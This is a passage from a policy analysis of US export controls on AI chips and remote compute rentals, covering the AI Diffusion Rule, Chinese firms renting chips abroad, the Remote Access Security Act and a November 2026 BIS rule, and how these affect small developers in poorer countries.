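An approved operator needed BIS's permission to rent out compute for such a model to a developer based in a middle-group country. As worded, this requirement applied even to the operator's data centres in the United States. Companies in allied countries that received chips without a licence also had to certify that they would not rent them out for this purpose, so the Kenyan company would have found it no easier to rent compute in Frankfurt than in Nairobi.

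An American provider without approved status could have trained the model on chips in the United States. BIS told such providers to treat the job as a "red flag" and ask whether the customer intended to export the finished model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that one was needed. But the largest American cloud companies had good reason to seek approved status because they wanted to build data centres abroad. That might have left few unapproved providers with enough chips for the job.

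Approved operators could still rent out compute for inference (running a finished model). They could also fine-tune models above the threshold, using up to 25 per cent of the number of operations in the original training.

### Taking a trained model home

The rule also created a new export-control category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. If a Kenyan company had trained a model in Virginia using 10²⁶ operations and wanted to download the weights to Nairobi, it would have needed a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have applied a presumption of denial. BIS reasoned that anyone who stole the weights could copy them indefinitely.

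The control on model weights also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules, so moving the weights from Malaysia to Kenya would have required a licence too. Sending Kenyan engineers to Virginia might not have avoided the licence requirement either, because US law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States and allied countries from this part of the rule, but not employees of companies based in middle-group countries.

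The company could have left the weights on an American server and sold access to the model over the internet, which the rule did not restrict. It would then have depended on an American provider to run a model it had paid for and trained itself. American companies, by contrast, could store their own advanced models in Kenya without a licence if the data centre was secure enough.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and thought the benefits of publishing such models outweighed the risks for the time being. The Kenyan company could therefore have brought its model home only by publishing its weights to everyone, including people in China. Publishing would have suited a university better than a company that needed to sell the model to recover $208 million.

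Developers could also build on an open model without a licence if the additional training took no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a benchmark based on the best open model, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.) The $175,000 run described earlier uses about one three-hundredth of that limit. Closed models were also exempt if their training took fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model, so the threshold could rise as open models improved.

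The rule's method of counting training operations could also have affected much smaller developers, many of which train partly on text generated by a larger model. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished text from a single model, the developer had to count the operations spent on generating that text. If the model that generated it was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that model. Suppose the Nairobi start-up had used that much unpublished text from a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, the rule would have put the start-up's small model above the threshold, at least until open models reached that level. The start-up could have avoided this by publishing the generated text.

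### Rich and poor countries in the middle group

Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* put the number of countries with capped imports at about 120. Counting all UN members outside the other two groups gives about 150. The table sorts them by the World Bank income groups in force when BIS issued the rule.

| Income group | United States and allies | Middle group | Arms-embargoed countries |
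|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 | 43 | 2 |
| Upper-middle | 0 | 47 | 6 |
| Lower-middle | 0 | 44 | 6 |
| Low | 0 | 17 | 9 |

The table omits Taiwan, which is not a UN member, and Venezuela, which the World Bank did not classify. No developing country was among the favoured allies, and every one without an arms embargo was in the middle group. But so were about two-thirds of high-income countries, including Switzerland, Singapore, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Poland. The ceilings would probably have mattered most in rich countries with plans for large data centres, and in a few big developing ones such as India. Malawi had the same ceiling as Switzerland but was much less likely to reach it.

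### What companies and governments said

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reported that chip and AI executives expected the rule to stifle development, while European Union officials feared losing access to chips they needed. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. Oracle, a cloud company, warned that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

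The European Commission objected that the rule treated EU members differently from one another, although they belong to a single market. It told Washington that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In February 2025, Microsoft asked the Trump administration to keep the security standards but remove the numerical limits on the middle group of countries. It said customers in those countries were worried about running short of American technology.

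Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supported the rule. In April 2025 it proposed letting middle-group countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with the US government. But it wanted to lower the 1,700-chip limit on orders without a licence, because smugglers could split large purchases into small ones. That change would have required licences for more of the mid-sized data centres from which latecomers might rent.

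These companies had money at stake. Nvidia and the cloud companies would have lost sales, while Anthropic competes with developers whose access to chips the rule would have limited. The best-known government objections came from Europe, even though more than two-thirds of the middle group were developing countries. Small developers there had little reason to protest because most could still have rented what they needed.

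### A rule that BIS did not enforce

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the head of the bureau told staff not to enforce it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), also said it burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations.

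The announcement did not repeal the rule, which remained part of the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about whether to comply. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors whether the announcement itself counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review new regulations. BIS sent a draft repealing parts of the rule to the White House in February 2026 but withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

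BIS's decision not to enforce the rule also caused confusion about older controls that the rule had rewritten. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to overseas subsidiaries of companies based in arms-embargoed countries. The diffusion rule folded this into its worldwide licence requirement, so when BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether the 2023 one still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

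In August 2026, the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website for importers and exporters, still barred approved operators from renting compute to middle-group developers for the largest closed models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule, so there are no figures on how long buyers in the middle group would have waited or how many BIS would have refused. BIS set up a public page to track how much of its ceiling each country had used, but last updated it on 15 January 2025. Some companies may have rushed orders or postponed data centres before May, but other changes in the chip market make such effects hard to isolate.

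The rule's text is better evidence of which burdens the government was prepared to impose than of how providers would have behaved. It put most of those burdens on companies that owned chips, and would have refused very few developers who only rented them. But a cloud company that could not tell how large a customer's training run would become might have questioned every large customer from the middle group of countries, or turned some away, even if training their models took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

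## Chinese firms renting abroad, and the Remote Access Security Act

After BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, little in American law stopped a Chinese company from renting advanced chips in another country. Newspapers soon reported several such rentals, each involving thousands of chips. An identity check would not have prevented them, because they were lawful. Members of Congress therefore proposed instead to let BIS require a licence for renting.

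### Three rentals outside China

INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, develops AI for finance and drug research. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced how it got access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold them, in 32 racks of 72 chips each, to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat put the racks in a data centre in Jakarta, where INF Tech could use them remotely.

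The other two companies are much larger. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, would use most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka through the Japanese company Datasection. In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, which created TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through the firm Aolani Cloud.

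| Developer | Location of the chips | Blackwell chips | Approximate equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| Tencent | Japan | Most of 15,000 | Up to 35,000 |
| ByteDance (planned) | Malaysia | 36,000 | 83,000 |

The last column counts each Blackwell chip as 2.3 H100s, based on total processing performance. At 40 per cent of peak speed, INF Tech's chips would take about three and a half months to match the compute used to train GPT-4, while the Nairobi start-up's would take about 25 years.

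The three rentals above are probably a small part of the total. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's supply of advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent. The three rentals add up to less than a fifth of those 670,000. That total is an estimate, however, and nobody outside the industry can count such contracts directly.

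The smallest of the three is more than 80 times the size of the Nairobi start-up's rental, so a rule aimed only at rentals this large could leave almost all latecomer developers unaffected. Whether a rule would be that narrow depends on how Congress and BIS write it.

### Why the rentals were lawful

Two separate questions decide whether such a rental is legal: whether the owner may have the chips, and whether the customer may use them.

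Exporters needed no licence at the time to send advanced chips to a local company in Indonesia, Malaysia or Japan. The headquarters test that BIS introduced in 2023 did require one if the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese company. ByteDance, for example, could not have bought the same chips for its Malaysian subsidiary without a licence. But the test applied to whoever received the chips, so it did not cover a company that only rented access to them.

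BIS had maintained since 2009 that providing computing power is not an export. Data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East could therefore generally sell access to customers in countries where exporting the chips themselves would require a licence, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Many companies built their business on this interpretation.

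The exceptions in BIS's 2009 advice, such as sharing unpublished technical documents or assisting weapons programmes, did not cover ordinary commercial work like INF Tech's.

The AI Diffusion Rule might not have changed this much either. A training run that reached the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have occupied INF Tech's chips for about a year and a half. At most, the rule's national ceilings could have made the chips harder for Indosat to buy.

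### BIS's guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on when training AI models for companies from arms-embargoed countries might require a licence. The guidance covered cases where someone knows, in the broad sense used in export law, that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

BIS described three situations that might require a licence. An exporter might need one to sell chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them to train such a model. A provider that already has the chips might need one before switching them to this purpose. An American might need one to help with the training, for instance as an engineer or contractor.

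The guidance did not require a licence for training a commercial chatbot or a model that prices insurance. The rental could go ahead unless BIS had evidence that INF Tech was working for Chinese military intelligence, in which case Indosat could not safely have continued.

A second document listed warning signs that chips might be going to a forbidden user. The signs included a customer that had never bought advanced chips before October 2022, when the American controls on China began, and one with an unclear or residential address. Another was a data centre that could not confirm it had the power and cooling to run the chips.

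These signs were reasonable, since smugglers often use new companies with no real premises, but they also describe many honest newcomers. A data-centre company founded in Nairobi in 2024 could not have bought chips before October 2022, and it might still be arranging its electricity supply. BIS told sellers to investigate such a company further, not to refuse it. But as with banks, a seller with plenty of other buyers might refuse it rather than investigate.

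### Identity checks on users of chips sold to China

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, agreeing to review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Blackwell chips remained too powerful to qualify.

The policy came with KYC conditions on remote users. A Chinese buyer needed procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and the applicant had to disclose remote users connected with certain other countries, such as Iran and Russia. BIS wanted to prevent Chinese cloud companies from renting the chips to anyone whose own purchase BIS would have refused.

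These conditions could affect latecomers that rent from Chinese clouds. If the Nairobi start-up went to a Chinese provider to avoid American checks but rented H200s that the provider had imported under this policy, it could still face a check. To avoid that, it would have to rent other chips, such as Chinese ones.

The conditions did nothing about rentals like INF Tech's, because they applied to chips going to China and INF Tech's were in Indonesia.

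### What the Remote Access Security Act would allow

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Existing law lets BIS control the export of an item, its re-export from one foreign country to another, and its transfer within a foreign country. The bill would also let BIS control remote access to an item.

The Remote Access Security Act defines remote access as access to an item under US export jurisdiction "by a foreign person through a network connection". The person must be in a different location from the item. A developer in Nairobi would be accessing such a chip remotely whether it was in Virginia or in a data centre across town.

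The definition also requires the Commerce Secretary to determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers careless as well as deliberate access. A provider that never asked who its customer was might therefore face a civil penalty, although the bill would not make criminal convictions easier.

Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a narrower version, S. 3519, in December 2025. It covers only users from four countries, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

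| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Users from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which sets specific controls |
| Services | Any network connection | IaaS |

The difference in users matters most to latecomers, and at least one supporter in the House seems to have overlooked it. According to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill covered users from those four countries. That describes the Senate text, since the House text names no country.

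Neither version would by itself require anyone to get a licence. As Freshfields point out, BIS would first have to write regulations specifying the countries, chips and uses that need one. If the Act became law tomorrow, INF Tech could keep using its chips in Jakarta until BIS acted.

The House text also sets few conditions on how BIS would use the power. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed of any planned regulation, including the risk it addresses and its likely effect on the American economy. It would not need their approval or have to consider the effect on foreign customers, which BIS also left out of its cost estimate for the 2024 proposal.

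### Developers outside China

The table shows which developers BIS could require to get a licence, assuming that the Secretary found a serious risk in each case.

| Developer | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, renting in Indonesia | Yes | Yes |
| Russian university, renting in Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian company with a Chinese parent | Yes | Unclear |
| Somali company, renting in Kenya | Yes | No |
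| Nairobi start-up, renting 64 H100s | Yes | No |
| German company, renting in Virginia | Yes | No |

The Malaysian case is unclear because the Senate text, as IAPS describes it, covers entities located or headquartered in the four countries and people subject to their jurisdiction. A company registered and managed in Kuala Lumpur might not be covered, even if a Shenzhen company owns all its shares. The jurisdiction clause might also cover a Chinese citizen working in Nairobi.

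Under the Senate text, BIS could not require the Nairobi start-up to get a licence. The text also leaves out most countries under an American arms embargo, including Somalia. If China does not count as a developing country, very few developers in developing countries could be refused a licence under the Senate text, and most of them are in Iran.

Under the House text, the start-up's protection would depend on the Secretary's judgement of whether the use of an item could pose a serious risk to American security. A small Swahili model is unlikely to be seen as such a risk, but the Secretary might make the determination for a whole class of chips instead of for each customer. BIS could then require a licence for large clusters wherever the tenant came from, with exceptions for allies. The AI Diffusion Rule had much the same structure.

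The Commerce Department has already used other powers to restrict access for customers worldwide. In 2026, the Secretary informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to transfer two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on the controls on military intelligence. IAPS thought it unclear whether those controls covered people who only used the models over the internet, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. Companies that are unsure how far a restriction extends may well apply it too broadly.

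The House text could settle that question in BIS's favour. According to IAPS, it appears to cover software as a service, so BIS could restrict the use of finished AI models as well as rented chips. Developers who never train their own models could then need permission too.

The House text would also cover rentals from wholly foreign providers, which the 2024 proposal did not. The Act's coverage depends on the item being accessed, and Nvidia's advanced chips generally remain subject to American export rules wherever they are. A developer could avoid such a rule only by using chips that are not subject to American jurisdiction.

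### Arguments for and against the Act

Supporters mostly argue that the rules for buying and renting chips should be consistent. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Senator McCormick argued that people who mean harm can train models on American chips and that BIS has no authority to require a licence. The Senate text lists some of its sponsors' fears, including mass surveillance, automated cyberattacks and AI systems that evade human oversight.

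FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a statement from a group that lobbies for tougher China policy, also calls remote access a dangerous loophole. The three rentals support this. If the chip controls are meant to limit how much compute Chinese developers have, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Shanghai or Jakarta.

The comparison is less convincing if the purpose is to keep control of the hardware, since the owner of a rented chip can still cut off the customer. Chinese companies that rent also still depend on foreign suppliers. Forcing them out of foreign data centres could give them more reason to buy Chinese chips, which American officials cannot control.

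Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat who supported the bill, argued that President Trump had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it, leaving no clear safeguards against remote use. He called the rule imperfect but wanted Congress to press the administration to act. Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate, and the Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 51–0.

The most detailed criticism comes from IAPS, which supports giving BIS authority over rented compute but warns that a broad law could give the government sweeping power over ordinary software services. It also thinks the Senate text is too narrow because it covers only IaaS. Many clouds also offer "platform as a service", in which the provider manages the machines and supplies the training tools. A Chinese developer could train the same model on such a platform without needing a licence.

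IAPS therefore recommends adding platforms to the Senate text while keeping its list of controlled items. It would accept the House's broader approach to finished models only if Congress set careful limits. Under this compromise, the Nairobi start-up would not need a licence, provided that Congress kept the Senate's list of countries.

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, objected to new chip controls more generally. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he urged Congress to leave them out of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. The industry benefits when Chinese companies rent chips, because Nvidia sells those chips. At $30,000 a chip, ByteDance's planned cluster alone would be worth more than a billion dollars.

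For latecomers, the more important burden is having to prove who they are, which neither side discussed much. A provider cannot refuse Chinese customers without checking who its other customers are. The Nairobi start-up might have to show that no Chinese company owns or controls it, even if the law then let it rent freely. These checks would bring back much of the screening in the 2024 proposal and extend it to foreign providers.

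Providers may begin some of that screening without a law requiring it. In July 2026, Freshfields advised data-centre companies to consider now how the Act would affect their customer checks and contracts. A cautious provider could start asking customers who owns them, or reserve the right to end a rental if the rules change. Developers would then bear some of the bill's burden even though Congress had not passed it.

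The effect on prices and supply could go either way. If INF Tech had to leave Jakarta, that would free enough compute for about 80 start-ups the size of the one in Nairobi. But Indosat might not have spent $100 million on the chips without a large tenant, and some future data centres might not open if their owners could not count on Chinese customers.

### A voluntary alternative

The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 takes a milder approach, relying on voluntary reports from cloud providers. These reports would not delay a developer's training or give the government a new way to refuse it access. They could still lead to more screening, because a provider has to know something about a customer to report anything useful. The main weakness is that a company with something to hide could choose a provider that doesn't take part. The government would then receive details about the participating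 providers' honest customers, including small foreign developers unfamiliar to a provider. However, providers would have less reason to drop these customers than under the 2024 proposal, because they would face no penalty for failing to report them.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

The Senate received H.R. 2683 on 13 January 2026, and Congress Docket's legislative tracker page, *H.R. 2683 Remote Access Security Act*, listed no later action when it was updated that summer. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, had also stalled in the Senate. Supporters therefore looked for a bill to attach it to that Congress was almost certain to pass. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the usual choice because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades.

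In June, Representative Mike Lawler, the bill's main sponsor in the House, proposed adding the House text to the NDAA almost word for word (Lawler 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members may vote on, allowed more than 300 and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. The list of amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* does not include Lawler's amendment.

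Other chip bills did better in the Senate. A news report republished as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) named three that senior senators planned to add to their version of the NDAA in July. These bills would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, require companies to track chips abroad, and press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them. Three conservative groups, including American Compass, later asked House leaders to keep the same three bills in the final text, but did not ask for the Act.

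*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its NDAA, but the Senate's version had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee. As of early December 2026, the Remote Access Security Act does not appear to have become law, either separately or as part of the NDAA. Negotiators could still add it to a final compromise. If they don't, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

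BIS has meanwhile acted without it, using its existing power over chip exports to issue the November 2026 rule.

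## The November 2026 rule on renting to companies from arms-embargoed countries

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts large compute rentals to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. It requires a licence for the chips that go into the foreign data centres serving those companies.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where others write "AI". The wording comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and does not limit the rule to unusually capable systems. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

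The same document requires licences for chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal includes the control on model weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Kenyan company that trained a very large closed model in Virginia could therefore move the weights to Kenya without the licence that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required.

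### Who has to apply for the licence

The company that moves the chips, not the renter, applies for the licence. For example, a server maker in California that sells 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Nairobi needs a licence if it knows that a Shenzhen company will rent 800 of them. The same applies to a dealer who ships the chips from one foreign country to another or passes them on within Kenya.

The seller must have "knowledge" of the rental at the time of the sale, but export law defines that term broadly, so the seller can't protect itself by avoiding the question.

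The rule can also apply after a data centre has bought its chips. Suppose the Nairobi data centre bought them for Kenyan customers, and the Shenzhen company asked to rent them two years later. The owner or operator would need a licence before renting out the 800 chips, even though the chips would stay in the same racks. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.

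The rule applies the headquarters test to the customer, so it covers data centres anywhere abroad that serve companies from arms-embargoed countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly described it as covering data centres in those countries. A Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese, but a company that a Zimbabwean founds and runs in London does not count as Zimbabwean. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China and names Macau separately.

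The rule can apply to data centres whose only connection to the United States is through their chips, for two reasons. First, American export controls cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and the new rule keeps that coverage worldwide. Second, BIS normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster pointed out that companies can't use that exemption here, so an American chip built into a Taiwanese server is still covered.

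The rule does not classify renting as an export. The law firm Wiley concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the position BIS had held since 2009 without entirely overturning it. A chip that goes from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is not exported, so the new requirement seems to leave a Chinese company free to rent it.

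### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A licence is necessary only if the data centre provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from the listed countries. The table expresses this limit in terms of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer Blackwell-generation B200. The calculations assume that the chips run for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The rental prices are illustrative.

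| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one chip | 15,800 | 36,000 |
| Number of chips at the limit | 760 | 333 |
| Price per chip-hour | $3 | $6 |
| Rent for 90 days | $4.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Operations in 90 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

In those 90 days, 760 H100s would do about 28 times as much computation as the $175,000 training run described earlier, but only about an eighth of the computation used to train GPT-4. The limit is therefore well below what is needed to train the most advanced models, but well above what a small company or university group usually rents. The Nairobi start-up's 64 H100s, for example, come to about 1 million TPP, one-twelfth of the limit.

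The rentals that prompted the rule are much larger than its limit. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta come to about seven times the limit, and Datasection's cluster near Osaka comes to about 45 times.

The limit may become stricter as chips improve, because TPP is based on the bit length that gives the highest result. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Rubin chip could perform up to 50 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which implies a TPP of about 200,000. At that rate, 60 Rubin chips would reach the limit, fewer than the 72 in one of Nvidia's large racks. Developers often train with longer numbers, for which Rubin's advantage is smaller, so those 60 chips might do much less training than 760 H100s. Unless BIS raises the limit, it will gradually affect smaller projects.

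### Adding up customers and sites

It is not entirely clear whose chips count towards the total. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity" from a listed country, which could mean that each customer has a separate limit. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and to the total at a data centre, which suggests that all such customers share one limit.

Whether each customer has its own limit or customers share one could matter to a small developer from a poor country. Suppose a data centre in Nairobi rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, and a research institute in the Democratic Republic of the Congo asks for 64. Each is under the limit on its own, but the total of 764 chips is slightly over it. If the limit is shared, the operator needs a licence to serve both, and would probably find it easier to refuse the institute.

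The rule could also affect customers from countries outside the list. As BIS words it, the requirement applies to chips going to a data centre that serves large customers from the listed countries, apparently even if the operator intends those chips for somebody else. If a Kenyan data centre has a Chinese tenant with 800 H100s and orders another 500 for local start-ups, the seller may need a licence for the new chips too, in which case the start-ups would have to wait for BIS's decision.

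Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between connected sites. The rule adds up the chips across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that operate as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. If a company rents 500 H100s to a Chinese customer at each of two linked sites, the total is 1,000 and the operator needs a licence. If the two sites work independently, each is counted separately and neither exceeds the limit.

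Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping separate computing power for customers from the listed countries. This might spare the Kenyan start-ups the wait. But an operator with two clusters can't use idle chips in one to serve customers of the other, so it may have to charge more or turn away more customers at busy times.

### The deadline for existing rentals

An operator that was already providing this much computing power to companies from the listed countries before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, BIS may impose "future export restrictions". Chips already on their way when the rule took effect may qualify for a separate 30-day grace period.

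The operator has to obtain the licence by the deadline, and applying by then may not be enough. Under a 1995 executive order, American agencies normally have up to 90 days to decide on an export licence application or refer it to the president. An operator that spent December collecting documents could still be without a decision on 17 February. It would then have to cut off its tenant or risk losing future chip deliveries.

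Export restrictions on the data centre would affect its other customers too. If Datasection, which operates the chips near Osaka, could no longer buy new ones, Japanese developers who rent from it would have to use older chips or switch providers. But if it dropped Tencent as a customer, thousands of chips might become available to them.

BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. This is formally more lenient than the presumption of denial that BIS has generally applied to Chinese companies wanting to buy such chips, but it makes the result hard to predict. According to an Axios report cited in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted limits on remote access because he worried about trade tensions with China, while the Treasury pressed for them. How BIS treats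 the first applications may depend on which department has more influence.

### The exemption for recommender systems

A commercial recommender system chooses which products, videos or posts to show a user. Online shops and social media companies rent large numbers of chips for this purpose, and the rule exempts these rentals. BIS reasons that recommendation does not pose the same threat to national security as training an advanced general-purpose model.

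The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since recommending videos is central to TikTok. If ByteDance used its planned 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia only for recommendations, the rule would not restrict remote access to them, even though that is more than 100 times the limit.

The same chips can also train a language model, so an operator has to know what its customer is doing as well as who it is. Experts disagree about how well providers can tell, as BSA and Heim and colleagues showed in the debate over earlier proposals. A customer could promise to run nothing else, but that would not protect an operator that knew of a high probability that the promise was false. Morrison Foerster also said that the relationship between this exemption and the February deadline needs attention.

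The exemption fits the business of large internet companies. A university in Kinshasa training a medical model would not benefit from it, even though the model would hardly seem a threat and the university would be very unlikely to reach the limit.

### Which countries are on the list

Inquisitr reported that there were 22 countries in Country Group D:5. The table lists what appear to be those countries, sorted by the World Bank's July 2025 income groups.

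| Income group | Countries |
|---|---|
| High | Russia |
| Upper-middle | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya |
| Lower-middle | Haiti, Lebanon, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Zimbabwe |
| Low | Afghanistan, Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria |
| Not classified | Venezuela |

The January 2025 count used for the AI Diffusion Rule included two more countries. Cambodia left the group because the State Department lifted its arms embargo in November 2025. The table also leaves out Cyprus, a high-income country whose embargo the United States has been suspending one year at a time. Macau, which the rule adds to the group, is also rich.

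On paper, the rule applies almost entirely to developing countries. Only one of the 22 is a high-income country, and the nine low-income ones make up more than a third of all low-income countries. A country gets on the list, which was not drawn up with AI in mind, because of an arms embargo. Embargoes often follow a civil war or a coup, and the countries under them tend to be poor.

### Which of them have companies that rent this much

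Renting 760 H100s for a year costs about $20 million at $3 an hour each, which is roughly 0.7 per cent of the Central African Republic's annual output. A developer there would run out of money long before it reached the limit.

The reported rentals of this size all involve Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress estimated that China could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The central estimate is more than 1,300 times the limit. The institute expected the figure to reach about 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The estimate is uncertain, but even the low end shows that the rule mainly affects China.

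Russia is the most plausible second case, since companies such as Yandex and Sberbank train large language models. But Western sanctions already keep many cloud providers from serving Russian companies. Iran also has AI researchers, and American sanctions already prohibit most business with them. The new rule may matter more when a provider in Asia or the Gulf, which doesn't have to follow all of these sanctions, wants to buy more American chips.

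Developers in the remaining countries are formally better off than they would be under the House version of the Remote Access Security Act. A Somali company that rents 64 H100s in Nairobi does not need a licence, and normally neither does its provider. The provider may still refuse the company, because any chips it uses could count towards the shared limit and the provider would have to keep track of them. A Somali customer worth a few thousand dollars a month may not justify that work, especially if the provider hopes to sell most of its allowance to a Chinese company.

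### Proving that a customer is not covered

The most widespread burden will probably fall on customers from countries that are not on the list. BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, said in summary that data centres serving such companies must identify their end users.

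To show that it has no Chinese parent, the Nairobi start-up would have to name its owners and, if another company owned it, say who owned that company and where its head office was. It might provide a company register extract, a list of shareholders and a signed promise to report any changes. None of this requires permission from the American government, but the start-up can't begin training until the provider is satisfied.

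The provider has to look for a wider range of ownership than the range that triggers a licence. Suppose the two founders each hold 40 per cent of the start-up, and a venture fund in Mauritius, with some money from an investor in Shanghai, holds the remaining 20 per cent. The start-up has no parent company in China, so the headquarters test does not cover it. But someone in China may hold an indirect stake through the fund, and the provider has to find out whether that person has any control. The founders may not know who the fund's investors are, and the fund may have promised to keep their names secret.

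The 2024 proposal would have counted an owner with less than 25 per cent only if that person had "substantial control". BIS's summary of the new rule refers to "any" ownership or control and gives no minimum stake. A cautious provider might therefore ask more about a small shareholder than under the 2024 proposal.

Resellers make the check longer because the rule covers indirect as well as direct access. Inquisitr reported that it applies to brokers too. If a Kenyan reseller rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre, the operator needs to know who uses them, because 800 could end up with one Chinese company. The reseller would have to question its own customers and perhaps reveal their names to the operator, which may be a competitor. The operator could avoid the problem by dropping the reseller.

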